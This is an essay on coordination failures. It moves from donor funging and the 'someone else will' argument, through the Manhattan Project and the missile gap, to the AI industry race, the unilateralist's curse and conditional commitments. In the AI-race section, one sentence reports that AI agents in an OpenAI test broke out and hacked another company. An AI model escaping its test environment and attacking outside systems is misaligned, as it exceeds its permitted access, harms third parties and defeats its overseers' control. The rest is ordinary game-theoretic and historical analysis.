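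GiveWell later tried "splitting", in which a large funder pays only its fair share of a charity's funding gap. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist Nageeb Ali thought this was defensible because it coordinates donors without anyone having to talk to each one. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that it works less well when gaps carry over from year to year. If the large funder always pays half, a small donor who gives $1 this year reduces next year's gap by $1 and the large funder's payment by 50 cents. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funging* objects that splitting treats small donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it.

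### "If I don't, someone else will"

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if one did not. Believing they are replaceable makes donors hold back from good projects, and it can also lead people to join dangerous ones.

Suppose three American companies would reach a dangerous capability after 24, 26 and 28 months, and a foreign company after 48. If only the leader stops, the capability is delayed by two months. If only one of the other two stops, the date does not change. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, yet if all three stop, the capability is delayed by two years, until the foreign company reaches it. Someone who says "someone else will" may therefore be right that the capability will arrive anyway, but badly underestimate how long it could be delayed.

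The example assumes that the rivals really are trying. In two famous races of the twentieth century, they mostly were not.

### The German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might make an enormously powerful bomb. He later recalled, in an account quoted by The Independent, that he feared someone would build it but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He changed his mind when war broke out and Germany seemed likely to try, and he eventually joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs.

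*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) reports that Hitler decided in June 1942 against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and because other weapons needed the materials and workers. The Allies did not know this. The article accepts that, with so little intelligence, the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942.

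A rough calculation supports that view. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have done 100 units of harm, an Allied bomb would have prevented all of it, and building the Allied bomb did 10 units of harm whether or not Germany was building one. The project was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. At 20%, building was the right choice, but perfect intelligence about Germany would have reduced the expected harm from 10 to 2, because the Allies would have built a bomb only if Germany was going to get one.

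In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that once it was evident, in late 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone. In March 1944 he had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

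Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Because people had found other reasons to continue, better information about Germany would probably not have stopped the project by then. Security officers also forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that somebody had acted on them.

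*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years, because few governments would spend 0.4% of national income on developing them in peacetime. The Soviet Union also relied heavily on stolen American secrets for its own bomb in 1949. The ten-year figure is a guess that nobody can test, but the project does seem to have made nuclear weapons arrive sooner.

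### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more missiles than they did. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, and it never had more ICBMs than the United States during those years.

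Part of the error came from counting what the Soviets could build instead of what they probably would. The Defense Department did not switch to probable numbers until January 1960. High estimates also strengthened the Air Force's case for more missiles and John F. Kennedy's case for the presidency. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

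A history published by the CIA (1975) blames a large gap in information, which spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed in late 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that the new intelligence showed exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, and lists no confirmed launchers at the site where Ellsberg placed all four. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a large force. Even the official range was far below what the Americans had feared.

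*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the American build-up brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. It also describes how the Soviet Union, in turn, misjudged American plans. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had closed the American one.

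These cases were chosen because the beliefs behind them were mistaken, so they do not show that races are usually imaginary. According to the essay, American intelligence also expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, the United States regularly underestimated how many weapons the Soviets would deploy. A government that had learned from 1961 to discount every warning would have underestimated Soviet forces for years.

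### The race between AI companies

AI companies apply the same reasoning to China and to one another. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not, the race would effectively be over. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads it as a commitment to keep racing because others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about restricting exports to China but thinks treating the situation as a contest between enemies makes a good outcome less likely.

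In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In September, after AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken out and hacked another company, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's plea for restraint. Amodei then called on the whole industry to slow down, according to Arab News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown over 'superintelligent' fears*. He still argued that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him.

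Critics doubt that the companies mean their warnings. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the people giving the warnings are also trying to win. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, takes the warnings more seriously but describes strong incentives to ignore them. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Martin also sees a shared fatalistic belief in the industry that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will.

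Martin calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither company wants to slow down without an assurance that the other will not exploit it. Whether an assurance would help depends on how each company values the possible outcomes. Suppose each values a world where both slow down at 10, one where both race at 4, racing alone at 8, and slowing down alone at 0. A company that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of slowing down expects 6 from slowing down and 6.4 from racing, so it races. If both reason this way, each gets 4 when it could have had 10. Both would slow down if each thought the other's chance of slowing down was above two thirds, so better information can solve this problem. But if each values racing alone at 12, it will race even when it is certain that the other will slow down. This is the true prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires a rule with penalties.

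The evidence does not settle which of these the companies face. The quick agreement in September suggests that "nobody else will slow down" was partly a guess the companies could have checked by asking each other. But agreeing is easy until someone has to delay a product, and four American executives cannot speak for China. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a deal could be even harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. There is good evidence that the companies are under competitive pressure, as they say, and that people have imagined races before, as their critics say, but neither fact shows what the others would do if one company stopped.

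### One actor goes alone

A group can also go wrong when most of its members judge correctly. Suppose ten actors can each take a harmful step, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor's estimate of a plan is its true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone. If the plan's true value is −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor approves it 16% of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The risk grows with the number of actors even if nobody is selfish or biased, as long as their errors are at least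 partly independent. If all four rely on the same report, they will make the same mistake, and the chance could fall as low as 16%.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits later stripped large areas of farmland. A less certain example is Rotblat, who at first told nobody about the bomb. Other physicists probably kept quiet for the same reason he did. He then confided in colleagues, which set off the British project.

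The curse also applies when any one actor can block a good plan. If ten countries must all ratify a treaty and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 65% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share what they know, but this doesn't help when the dangerous step is publishing the information. They can also become more cautious on their own. Under the paper's assumptions, two actors should ignore any plan that seems worth less than 0.54, and four should ignore any that seems worth less than 1. This requires no communication, but each actor must guess how many others there are. Another option is to let the group decide, by a vote or by following an existing institution, while each actor remains free to disagree. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused some genetic engineering experiments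 until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on guidelines.

All these remedies have a cost when the lone actor is right. The table compares the harmful step with a good one whose value is hard to see, so that each of the ten actors approves it only 20% of the time:

| Approvals needed | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead | Chance that the good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 89% |
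| 2 | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 7% | 32% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 0.6% |

A majority vote prevents nearly every mistake but also blocks nearly every unpopular good idea. The milder rule of asking for a second opinion removes more than half of the risk and keeps most of the benefit.

Ellsberg is the standard example of the principle's drawback. Ten years after the missile gap, he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have wanted the papers published.

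*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that society already discourages lone actors too much through conformity, loyalty and punishment. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. A commenter objects that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, and officials hiding the facts about a war were hardly doing that. The examples are therefore weak evidence against a rule for people who do share a goal.

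The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of decisions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that many institutions already catch the errors of optimists. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials will test for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later stage will catch the mistake. He puts future AI in all three groups.

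### Insiders and outsiders

People who share a goal and have the same information about each other can still undermine one another if they start from different baselines. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* predicted that a hundred people who each pursue their own route to success would often work at cross-purposes in this way.

Suppose an employee of an AI company and a campaigner both want to reduce the chance of disaster. The employee assumes that development will continue whatever anyone does, and works to make the company's systems safer. The campaigner assumes that public pressure can stop development. Each can gain a little at the other's expense. By arguing in public against a halt, the employee wins influence inside the company but weakens the campaign. By urging safety staff to resign, the campaigner draws attention to the danger but leaves the company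 with fewer people working on safety. The figures are invented reductions in risk, in percentage points:

| What they do | If development will continue | If development can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither undermines the other | 6 | 10 |
| Only the employee argues against a halt | 7 | 3 |
| Only the campaigner urges staff to resign | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

The employee, using the first column of figures, calculates a gain of 1 from arguing against a halt, whatever the campaigner does. The campaigner, using the second, calculates a gain of 2 from urging resignations, whatever the employee does. Both reason correctly from their own baselines, but together they get a worse result in either future than if neither had interfered with the other.

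They could avoid this without agreeing on the chance of stopping development. The employee's argument does more good than harm only if that chance is below 12.5%, and the campaigner's appeal only if it is above about 67%. Suppose the employee puts it at 5% and the campaigner at 80%. If a conversation moved them to 15% and 60%, they would still disagree strongly, but each would have a reason to stop undermining the other. Planners who condition on one future never make this comparison, because they don't estimate what their actions would do in the other.

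A similar disagreement arose in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In the same interview, Amodei called Anthropic a "most responsible player" and said that Coxon had been criticising the industry as a whole, although Coxon had named Anthropic. Both men thought the danger was serious, but Coxon left while Amodei stayed to look for what he called a middle way.

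### Stating plans, making conditional promises and dividing the work

The easiest remedy is for people to say what they expect to happen and what they will do about it. This should work well for the employee and the campaigner, who want the same thing, and for the two funders who each left the job to the other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement partly to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Each signatory now knows that the others see the problem, and that they know the other signatories see it too.

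Openness works less well when someone gains by misleading others. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate him, and the SCI donor would have done better by keeping quiet. GiveWell's compromise reduced the penalty for honesty but did not remove it. Others have little reason to believe a rival's statement about its weapons or AI research unless someone can check it. Amodei offered to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This access would let rivals check whether a company was keeping its promises, provided the evaluators could report what they found.

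A conditional commitment ("I will if you will") removes the danger of being the only one to pay or slow down. The two companies that value slowing down together at 10 could both safely sign one, since neither would have to act unless the other did. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues for getting the same result by law, because caution is no longer a disadvantage if every developer has to follow the same rules.

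Such promises can fail for the same reason as the ten-country treaty. If ten companies are each 90% likely to sign, requiring eight signatures instead of ten raises the chance of an agreement from 35% to 93%. The signers must then accept that up to two rivals may carry on. That might be tolerable if the two are far behind, but if one is the leader, the agreement may achieve very little.

A community can also divide its effort across scenarios, which doesn't require everyone to agree about the future. Suppose ten people can prepare for either of two scenarios, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Their impact in each scenario equals the square root of the number of people who prepared for it, so four people achieve twice as much as one. If all ten separately choose the more likely scenario, their expected impact is 0.6 × √10, or about 1.9. If seven prepare for the more likely scenario and three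 for the other, it is about 2.3. Each person can still specialise in one scenario, which is usually more efficient than splitting their time.

This advice assumes that small teams are useful. If work on the second scenario achieves nothing with fewer than five people, sending three is a waste. The members also need to know what the others have chosen. If all ten notice that the second scenario is neglected and move to it at the same time, their expected impact falls to about 1.3, lower than if nobody had moved.
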